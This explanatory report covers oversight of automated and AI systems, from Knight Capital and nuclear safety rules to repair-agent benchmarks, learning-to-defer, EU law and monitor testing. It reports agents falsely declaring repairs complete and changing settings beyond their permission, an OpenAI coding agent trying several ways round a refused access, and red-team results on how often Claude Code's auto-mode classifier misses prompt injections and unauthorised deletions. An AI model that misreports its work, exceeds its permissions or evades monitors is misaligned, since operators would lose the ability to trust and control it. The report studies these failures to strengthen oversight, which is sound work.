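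Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, and it never retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and eventually lost over $460 million.

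Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for this account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool didn't raise alerts or even display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already.

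The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over those 45 minutes. An automatic stop tied to the $2 million limit could have acted within seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If a person needed five minutes to respond, the firm would lose about $50 million in that time, so even an alarm with a 1% chance of being real would have justified a stop costing up to about $500,000. Nobody could have known the exact rate that morning, but before a firm connects its router to the market, it can estimate how fast the router could lose money.

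Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. The rollback restored a version that nobody had recently shown to work. The staff could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

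### The nuclear industry's 30 minutes

Designers of nuclear plants require the plant to stay safe on its own until a person can respond. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. It states that safety systems should start automatically in response to such faults and that no human action should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes.

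The 30-minute rule is a design principle, and ONR says it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once. The rule gives them time to understand the situation and forces designers to build safety systems with enough capacity, such as a large enough supply of cooling water.

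Regulators differ on when the period begins. The Western European regulators' association counts from the event that starts the fault, while ONR counts from the moment the operator learns that a safety system is needed. If the operator's task then takes five minutes, the plant must tolerate a delay of at least 35 minutes from that moment. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

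The rule has exceptions. A crane driver who hears an alarm may need far less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load and the right response is always to stop. ONR also allows more realistic estimates of response time in some analyses, including those of severe accidents.

By design, operators have more authority to start the safety systems than to stop them. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, and they can step in if it fails. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly while it is still needed. An organization running an AI agent could apply the same principle by letting any engineer stop the agent but requiring a separate check before it restarts.

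As with the 30-minute rule, it is useful to ask how long an AI system's automatic safeguards can keep the harm acceptable if nobody intervenes. For the payment system, the answer depends mainly on how much fraud the fallback rule allows. The rest of the rule is harder to copy, because nuclear designers analyse a defined set of faults in advance and know what a safe shutdown looks like. Operators of an AI agent can't list its possible faults nearly as well, and their alarms may be much less reliable. If four alarms in five are false, stops that nobody can quickly reverse will cause a lot of needless disruption.

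### When the response causes the outage

Automatic responses can cause outages of their own. Suppose ten servers each run at 80% of capacity, and a faulty health check wrongly removes three of them. The other seven must carry the work of eight fully loaded servers, so their load rises to 114% of capacity. They slow down and fail the health check too, so the software removes them and the whole service shuts down.

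*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) notes that restarting a service can corrupt data it was still processing, and that rolling back a healthy copy of a service can reduce capacity just as demand rises. The paper argues that choosing which repair to consider should be separate from deciding whether it is safe enough to carry out, and that many automated methods combine the two. The repair most likely to succeed may still be a bad choice if its failure would do more damage than the fault.

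This is a strong objection to unlimited automatic action, but a weaker one to responses with firm limits. In the example with ten servers, a rule that software may remove only one without human approval would keep the load at 89%. Engineers can also try a response on a small part of the system first, measure whether it helped, and reverse it automatically if it didn't. The harm a mistake causes matters as much as how often it happens. Uber acknowledges that its deployment tool Micro Deploy occasionally rolls back a healthy version, but considers this "better safe than sorry". That is reasonable when a mistake delays a release, but not when it needlessly shuts down the whole service.

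### AI agents that repair production systems

A more ambitious response is to let an AI agent find and fix the cause of an alarm. Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of the work of responding to faults in machine-learning systems, so an agent that could do it reliably would save a lot of time. Recent tests suggest that agents often find the right fix but don't reliably carry it out safely or check that it worked.

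*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 3,000 trials on 20 repair tasks in running applications, including an online shop and business management software. Twelve of the tasks involved several faults. An agent had an hour for each repair. To pass, it had to restore normal service under continuing traffic, protect the data and change only what the task allowed. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Across all models, the pass rate was 35%.

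Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41% of those trials still failed. Some agents declared success before the service had recovered, and others made harmful changes after the correct repair. In 448 of the 1,948 failed trials, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change.

The agents' own reports of success were poor evidence that they had fixed the problem. In 595 trials on tasks with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the solution. It declared the task complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An operator therefore needs an independent check of the service before closing an incident. More reasoning helped little. Among eight models with five settings for reasoning effort, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8%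 at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost more than doubled.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. Agents faced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, rather than one incident at a time, and had to work out what was wrong from a stream of alerts. They tested one set of fixed rules and nine methods based on language models, each with two different models. The fixed rules did best, but repaired only 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

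Some methods left users worse off than not intervening. Tian and colleagues measured how much user traffic suffered errors or long delays, and compared it with a run in which nobody intervened. The harm ranged from 77% to 151% of the harm in that run. It was above 100% for seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, including the fixed rules, although two of the seven exceeded 100% by no more than about 3%.

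In one run, Claude Code identified the service affected by a bad release. The right repair was a rollback, which a canary system would have started with. Claude Code first tried two configuration changes that didn't work and a patch that the test's safety controls rejected. By the time it rolled the service back, too little time remained for the repair to count.

These conditions were unusually severe. The faults lasted only four to twelve minutes, each agent had less than two minutes per turn, and the researchers used relatively cheap models. Tian and colleagues note that leading agents repaired up to 78.5% of faults in an earlier test with one fault at a time. The low repair rate is therefore better evidence of how agents perform under heavy pressure than of how they normally perform, although operators would most want their help during a major incident.

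People may still make some repairs much more safely than automated systems do. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

Restricting what an agent may do seems to help. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) compared several methods in 500 trials across five types of failure. Its own method, GuardedAct, limits the possible actions and tests each one in an isolated copy of the system (a sandbox) before using it on the real one. The paper defines collateral damage as the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

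| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 64% | 25.6% |
| Fixed rules | 66% | 19.8% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% |

Limiting the actions without testing them in the sandbox still caused 14.2% collateral damage, so both safeguards appear to matter. GuardedAct could also reverse 90% of its failed repairs, compared with 55% for the unrestricted language model. The researchers were testing their own method on failures they had chosen, and a sandbox may not reproduce the load and data of a real service. Even so, the comparison supports letting a repair agent take a short list of reversible actions on its own and only propose any others.

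## Which cases should, or by law must, go to a person?

Reviewers can check only a small share of a fast service's outputs, so operators have to choose which cases people will see, except where the law requires human review.

### The dispute over human authority

In a SiliconANGLE opinion piece, *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim calls the idea that people can supervise such systems one decision at a time "a comforting fiction". He argues that human review doesn't stop a failure at machine speed and at best explains it afterwards. He wants AI systems to do the monitoring, while people set the rules, decide when a system must escalate or halt, and answer for the results. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But in Anthropic's test of approval prompts,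 a model judge caught far more dangerous commands than people did, which supports part of his case.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that software can handle low-risk, reversible actions, but says people must review actions that are irreversible, have a large impact, reach outside the organisation, are new to the system or are ones in which the system has little confidence. It also recommends leaving people some decisions that software could make, so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills. This addresses Bainbridge's worry that operators who only watch a machine lose the ability to take over from it.

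The two positions differ less than they seem to. Kazim's model requires actions to be reversible, so it doesn't cover an agent that is about to delete a company's only backup. The other side doesn't ask anyone to read a million outputs a day. People can keep authority without approving individual actions, for example by reviewing an agent's plan before it starts work.

The main disagreement is about consequential decisions that software seems to make more accurately than people do. An operator who cares only about the number of errors would leave these decisions to the software. Someone who believes that a person should answer for stopping a family's benefits would want a person to decide, even if that meant a few more errors. Testing can show which arrangement produces fewer errors, but not how many extra errors to accept for the sake of accountability.

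### Learning to defer

The simplest way to choose cases is to send people the ones in which the model has little confidence. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace this approach, called rejection learning, back to 1970. Its weakness is that it ignores how well the person would do. Learning to defer, which other researchers proposed in 2018, also estimates the reviewer's chance of error. A cost-based version of the rule sends a case to a person if

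model's expected loss > reviewer's expected loss + cost of the review.

The expected loss is the loss from each possible error multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible errors. The gain from a review is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side.

Suppose a fraud costs the full amount of the payment, blocking an honest payment costs $20, and a review costs $1. The reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The model takes whichever action has the lower expected loss.

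| Payment | Chance of fraud | Model's choice | Model's expected loss | Reviewer's expected loss plus $1 | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10% | Block | $18.00 | $14.60 | $3.40 |
| $50 | 10% | Let through | $5.00 | $5.60 | −$0.60 |
| $500 | 50% | Block | $10.00 | $53.00 | −$43.00 |
| $500 | 0.5% | Let through | $2.50 | $5.48 | −$2.98 |

Only the payment in the top row should go to a person. The $50 payment is just as likely to be fraudulent as that one, so a rule based on confidence alone would treat the two alike. That rule would also send the payment with a 50% chance of fraud to a reviewer, because the model is least certain about it. Blocking that payment is better, because it risks only $20, while a reviewer would let through one fraud in five.

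The result depends on the reviewer's error rate. If that rate rose above 25%, it would be better to leave even the $500 payment in the top row to the model. The operator has to measure the rate under working conditions, because reviewers make more errors after seeing a wrong suggestion than they would unaided.

The model's expected loss is higher when a mistake would be harmful and irreversible, so the rule sends people many of the cases that advocates of human authority care about. But it doesn't send them a case, however serious, if they would do worse than the model. An operator who wants a person to decide such cases anyway has to add that as a separate requirement.

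### Limited reviewers

When more cases qualify than people can review, the operator can rank them by expected gain and start at the top. If some reviews take longer than others, ranking cases by gain per minute makes more sense. A two-minute review that gains $3.40 is a better use of time than a ten-minute review that gains $6.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that an analyst who is better than everyone else should take the cases the others are most likely to get wrong. Suppose Anna gets 5% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones wrong, while Ben gets 6% and 30% wrong. If they split one easy case and one hard case, giving Anna the hard one leads to 0.16 expected errors, compared with 0.35 if Ben takes it. Capacity limits also have to apply to short periods. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on fraud review, sets them for each batch of cases, because a workload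 that is manageable over a month can still be impossible on a particular day.

Alves and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai tested assignment under such limits. They used a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications. Their method, DeCCaF, estimated how likely a classifier and each of nine analysts were to decide each flagged case correctly. It then searched for the assignment with the lowest total cost that gave the classifier and each analyst the required number of cases, about a tenth of those flagged.

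The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 flagged applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057. The two columns differ in how many honest applications the alert model flagged.

| Who decided | 5% of honest applications flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every flagged application rejected) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
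| Classifier and analysts, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Classifier and analysts, older learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Classifier and analysts, DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Compared with random assignment, DeCCaF cut the cost by 15% in the left-hand column and 9% in the right-hand column. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% across six combinations of alert rate and error cost. DeCCaF was significantly better than the older method in five of the six.

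The study's main weakness is that its nine analysts were simulated. Their error rates followed a formula based on the details of each application, and a model can learn such a pattern more easily than the habits of real people. The simulated analysts also never got tired. The experiment fixed everyone's workload, so it shows who should take a case but not how many cases should go to people.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated 125 actions by software agents and a reviewer who tires. The reviewer judged the first 25 cases perfectly, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42% when the reviewer checked only 64% of the actions, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

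Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. That assumption is reasonable, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. However, two-thirds of the actions in the simulation counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulation shows that extra reviews can do harm, but an operator can't rely on its 64% figure.

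Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as the cautious one. Human reviewers might disagree less or more than this, but an organisation should decide how much risk it accepts before it estimates anyone's error rate.

### When the queue grows

Sending a case to a person can delay later cases. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can answer questions itself or send them to experts. They assume the experts are always right. The system should send a question to an expert if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes.

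Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and the model is right 85% of the time at a given level of confidence. The expected cost of using its answer is $1.50. If sending one more question to an expert costs $1 when the queue is short and $2 when it is long, the question should go to an expert only when the queue is short. At these costs, the system should use the model's answer only if the model's accuracy is at least 90% when the queue is short, or at least 80% when it is long.

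Saketos and colleagues used medical exam questions to test whether it helps to take account of the experts' queue. It made no difference when the experts could answer each question before the next arrived. When they were slower, a method that ignored the queue did much worse.

If the queue is long because the model has developed a fault, lowering the standard would make the system accept more of the model's answers just when they had become less reliable. For consequential actions, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a safer response, which is to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain. To detect overload in time, it recommends tracking how long approvals have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the system.

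Deferral also determines what the operator can learn, because nobody checks the model's answer when the system uses it. If the model scores well by chance in its first few reviews at some level of confidence, a system that relies on the average will stop sending such cases to experts, and the operator will never learn that the estimate was too high. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious estimate. In a run of 50,000 questions, if nine of the first ten reviewed answers are right, their formula puts the accuracy at about 16% instead of 90%, so more cases go to experts. After 900 right answers out of 1,000, the estimate is 84%.

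Even a cautious estimate becomes outdated, because the method assumes that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. If drift made the model worse at questions it no longer passed to a person, few new labels would reveal the decline. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, add that a backlog of cases delays the labels that reviewers do provide. An operator can help detect such a decline by having people review a random sample of cases, whatever the model's confidence.

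### Dividing 14,400 reviews

Take a service with a million outputs a day and 20 reviewers, who each check 120 outputs an hour for six hours. Together they can do

20 × 120 × 6 = 14,400 reviews,

which covers 1.44% of the outputs. A reasonable plan would be to choose 11,400 cases by expected gain and 3,000 at random.

Reviewing the ranked cases prevents the most harm of the kinds the operator already knows how to predict. But the ranking depends on good estimates, and false alarms can easily fill the list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. If the operator sent every alarm to a person, the false ones would take up 88% of the 11,400 places for review.

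The random cases can reveal faults that the model is confident about. By the sampling formula given earlier, 3,000 random outputs have a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that affects 0.1% of outputs. But a reviewer also has to recognise it. If reviewers recognise half of the examples they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

The operator would need about 6,000 random reviews to get back to a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once, which would leave 8,400 for the ranked cases. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the chance with 3,000 reviews would be about a third, and training reviewers or giving them better tools might help more than enlarging the sample. A sample of 3,000 contains only three examples of the fault on average, so the team also needs a way to notice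 when two errors found by different reviewers have the same cause.

If reviewing each of the 3,000 ranked cases that the random sample displaces would have saved 30 cents, before counting reviewers' time, the sample costs $900 a day in lost savings. A fault in 0.1% of outputs affects 1,000 outputs a day and, at $20 each, costs $20,000 a day. So the sample pays for itself if, about once every three weeks, it leads to one such fault being repaired a day sooner. An operator might choose a smaller sample if its system rarely changes, or a larger one if it releases a new model every week.

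An operator can't rank a whole day's cases in real time, because the most valuable case may arrive at 11 p.m. The operator can instead set a threshold, such as the expected gain that 1.14% of yesterday's outputs exceeded, and adjust it during the day.

Reviews of the random cases can wait because those outputs have already gone out, so reviewers can fit them around urgent cases such as payments on hold. With five reviewers on duty at any moment, the ranked cases take up 79% of their time and the random ones fill the rest. If ranked cases always go first and arrive evenly through the day, they wait about half a minute on average, even though no reviewer is ever idle. The operator must still choose the random outputs from the whole day, not just from the quiet hours when reviewers have time to read them.

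Each escalation also needs an owner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a flag can stay unread, move from team to team, or leave an agent suspended indefinitely. The design should specify what the system pauses, who decides, and what happens if nobody answers.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

Automatic checks can sometimes escalate so few cases that people can review them all. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes a monitor built with OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor reads the sessions of the company's internal coding agents after they end, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls. Within 30 minutes, it gives each session a category and a severity level, and it passes suspicious ones to people. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local setups, was not monitored.

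In five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. A single reviewer could spend half an hour on each. Many of the alerts came from tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

Some of the alerts were useful. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them.

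The 30-minute limit applies to the monitor's review, and Tarre doesn't report how soon a person reads an alert. An agent can also do a lot of harm before its session ends. OpenAI says a faster monitor would be more valuable for security and might eventually check actions before they run. The monitor it described in July for long-running agents can already pause a session.

OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, as well as others that people would probably have missed. This is a weak test, because employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its behaviour from the monitor might also hide it from them. If employees had reported only 30 incidents, the monitor could have flagged them all and still have a miss rate of almost 10% for incidents of that kind. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss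 rate on real traffic.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would help less here than in the payment example. If one unflagged session in 20,000 contained serious misbehaviour, a sample of 3,000 would have a 14% chance of including such a session. Sampling would also show human readers many harmless conversations, whereas under OpenAI's arrangement people see only those that look problematic.

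### What the law requires

European law rarely requires a person to approve every case. More often it requires that a person be able to intervene, or that a company keep records and monitor how its system performs. The table covers the main rules of the European Union's AI Act, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and regulation on algorithmic trading.

| Rule | Must a person approve every case? | Must a person be able to intervene? | Applies from |
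|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 (automatic logs) | No | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 (duties of users) | No | Yes, through competent overseers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 72 (monitoring by the provider) | No | No | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
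| GDPR, Article 22 (automated decisions) | No, but it restricts significant decisions made without a person | Often, if the person affected asks | Already applies |
| Regulation 2017/589 (algorithmic trading) | No | Yes | Already applies |

The four AI Act articles concern high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Other systems are high-risk because they are built into products that safety law already covers.

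The EU changed the dates in July 2026, when it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

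### The power to override and stop

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A person on the loop can do all of this without approving any output in advance.

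Having a stop button doesn't ensure that someone will press it at the right moment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that authorities could use a checklist to test compliance, with items such as whether there is a stop button, but that this may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak safeguard, as the earlier chest X-ray example suggests.

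The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises a face from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. Two people looking at similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. If the second person always agreed with the first, it would stay at 10%.

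EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can have especially serious consequences. Where the rule applies, the required reviews come before any chosen by expected gain. With 1,000 matches a day, they would use 2,000 of the 14,400 reviews in the earlier example, even if each took only 30 seconds.

### Logs, overseers and monitoring after release

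Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Without these records, an overseer would find it hard to work out what had gone wrong, but the requirement doesn't give anyone the power to stop a system.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of risks. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that they must suspend use of a system that presents a risk. The text of *Article 26* allows banks and other financial institutions to meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

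Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* stress that an overseer needs AI literacy, training and authority. An employee who must ask a manager before overruling the system has little authority, especially if the system acts within seconds.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after release. FPF notes that the European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan. The amended *Article 113* postpones the Act's definition of high-risk systems and most of the duties for them. But the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not include the chapter containing Article 72, so Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect until the definition of a high-risk system also applies.

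### Significant decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. A single declined payment for a pair of shoes probably isn't significant enough, but closing someone's bank account could be.

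The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

A company that relies on one of these exceptions therefore has to be ready to review decisions on request, rather than review every one. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 10,000 applications a day and 2% of the applicants ask for a person to review the decision. At 15 minutes each, the 200 cases take 50 hours, enough work for nine reviewers. The other 9,800 applicants get no human review. Some of them may not know they can ask, so the share of refusals that reviewers overturn would be a poor estimate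 of the model's overall error rate.

A company can also avoid the restriction by having a person make the decision. But if that person approves every refusal without reading the file, the decision is still effectively automated, and relying on that approval to satisfy the law would be risky.

### Stopping an algorithm that trades

The trading rules show how the law can divide the work when nobody has time to approve each action. Under Article 16 of the EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, as reproduced by Better Regulation, an investment firm must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must do this monitoring. The firm's systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the event, and the firm must be ready to act on them as soon as possible. The companion rules for trading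 venues, published by EUR-Lex, set the same limit on the grounds that alerts must be almost instantaneous to be effective.

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. This function can't reverse completed trades.

A fast alert also needs a fast response. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an alert after five seconds would have come when they had reached about $12.5 million. If someone had then taken five minutes to decide to cancel everything, the positions would have grown by another $750 million.

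## How do we know that the monitors themselves work?

Most published descriptions of monitors include no formal evaluation of whether the monitor works. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report a test offline or in controlled settings, and only nine report one in live production.

Of the 45 without an evaluation, 42 come from outside the academic literature, mainly from websites for monitoring tools. The lack of a test on a product's website doesn't show that the product fails, but buyers can't tell from the site how many faults it would miss. The existing tests mostly measure detection accuracy and speed. Only two are user studies, so there is little evidence on whether engineers make better decisions with a monitor.

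The evidence is weakest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 come from outside the academic literature and 33 are tool websites. One company, Coralogix, claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another, Superwise, claims to monitor more than 10 billion model outputs. These figures measure how much the products are used, not how well they detect faults.

Monitors for generated text are also harder to test. Engineers can eventually check a fraud monitor against disputed payments, but to check a model judge they need people to grade the same answers. People disagree about grades, and a result for one chatbot may not hold after its operator changes the model or the prompt. The review excluded methods that researchers had tested only on benchmarks, unless practitioners had developed or used them, so there is more laboratory evidence on safety classifiers and model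 judges than the review's counts suggest. The main shortage is of evidence from live services.

### Four ways to test a monitor

| Method | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Miss rate and detection delay for the kinds of fault planted | Miss rate for faults nobody thought of |
| Replay of past incidents | Whether and when the monitor would have raised an alarm | Miss rate for incidents nobody noticed |
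| Random human audit | Miss rate on real traffic | Miss rate for rare harms, unless the sample is huge |
| Independent red-teaming | Miss rate against people looking for weaknesses | Miss rate in ordinary use |

Engineers can test a monitor by deliberately causing a fault, such as corrupting a data field, slowing a server or making an agent call the wrong tool, and recording whether the monitor raises an alarm and how soon. Naveed and colleagues recommend including faults that span several layers of a system and checking whether the monitor identifies the component where the fault began.

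If a monitor catches 92 of 100 planted faults, its miss rate on such faults is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. That interval accounts only for chance, not for a poor choice of faults, and planted faults may be unusually easy to spot. In Xu and Gao's comparison, a simple classifier found injected errors far more often than natural ones.

A planted fault can also test the people who respond, if they don't know about it in advance. Knight Capital would have passed a test that checked only whether its software noticed an error, but nobody acted on the warning emails.

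Engineers can test a monitor with a replay, running it over the records of a past incident to see when it would have raised an alarm. This tests the monitor on real faults, but only on those somebody noticed. Engineers also need to hold some incidents back while they design the monitor, because a good score on the incidents they designed it around is weak evidence of how it will handle the next one. A recording can't show what an agent would have done if the monitor had blocked it.

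Red-teamers look for harmful cases that the monitor lets through. Their results depend on their skill and don't show how often anyone would attempt such attacks in practice. The test is more convincing if they keep some attacks secret, so that engineers can't adjust the monitor to those particular cases.

### The cases nobody flagged

To calculate a miss rate, an operator needs to know how many harmful cases the monitor caught and how many it missed. Staff can count the catches by reviewing the alarms. The misses are among the unflagged cases, which people rarely read.

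Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its monitor flags 5,000 outputs, including 800 of the harmful ones, so its true miss rate is 20%. The other 200 harmful outputs are among the 995,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 5,000. If people audit 3,000 of the unflagged outputs at random, they have only a 45% chance of finding at least one harmful output.

Suppose they see none. The operator can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged outputs are harmful, but that still allows for 995 misses. The miss rate could be anywhere from zero to

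995 / (995 + 800) ≈ 55%.

Auditors would have to read around 150,000 outputs to find about 30 of the missed cases, which is enough for a rough estimate. At 30 seconds per output, that would take 1,250 hours, or longer if the auditors overlook some of the harm themselves.

Naveed and colleagues suggest prioritizing cases where the monitor is uncertain, where monitors disagree, or where a mistake would be serious. If the 50,000 unflagged outputs with the highest risk scores contained 150 of the 200 misses, a random 3,000 of those outputs would include about nine. Multiplying nine by 50,000 / 3,000 gives an estimate of 150. The other 50 misses would be cases that the monitor scored as safe. The operator could find any of them only by also sampling the remaining 945,000 outputs.

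### Why one monitor has miss rates of 7% and 81%

Several groups have tested Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

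On these secret attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of them, its new miss rate would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%.

The published drop from 12% to 7% covers the shared and secret attacks together. The improvement on the secret attacks is good evidence that the changes did more than fix known cases. But Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks, or whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless actions. It also warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

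A good score can also reflect the model rather than the monitor. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The repeats are not independent, so it is safer to count scenarios, and zero successes in 72 is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. More importantly, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode's checks, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch.

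Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a far less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave an agent 128 tasks that involved deleting stored files or old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, or restarting services. The user's aim was clear, but the scope or the risk often wasn't, and there were similar items close by that the user had not authorised the agent to touch. The researchers used a fixed rule based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment to determine what the user had authorised, and counted any change to something else as unsafe.

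The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe changes, or 81% (95% confidence interval: 74% to 87%). The classifier never examined 51 of these, because auto mode allows file edits inside the project folder without a check. It allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe changes it did examine, or 70%. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. In the other three types of task, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe changes, or 64%.

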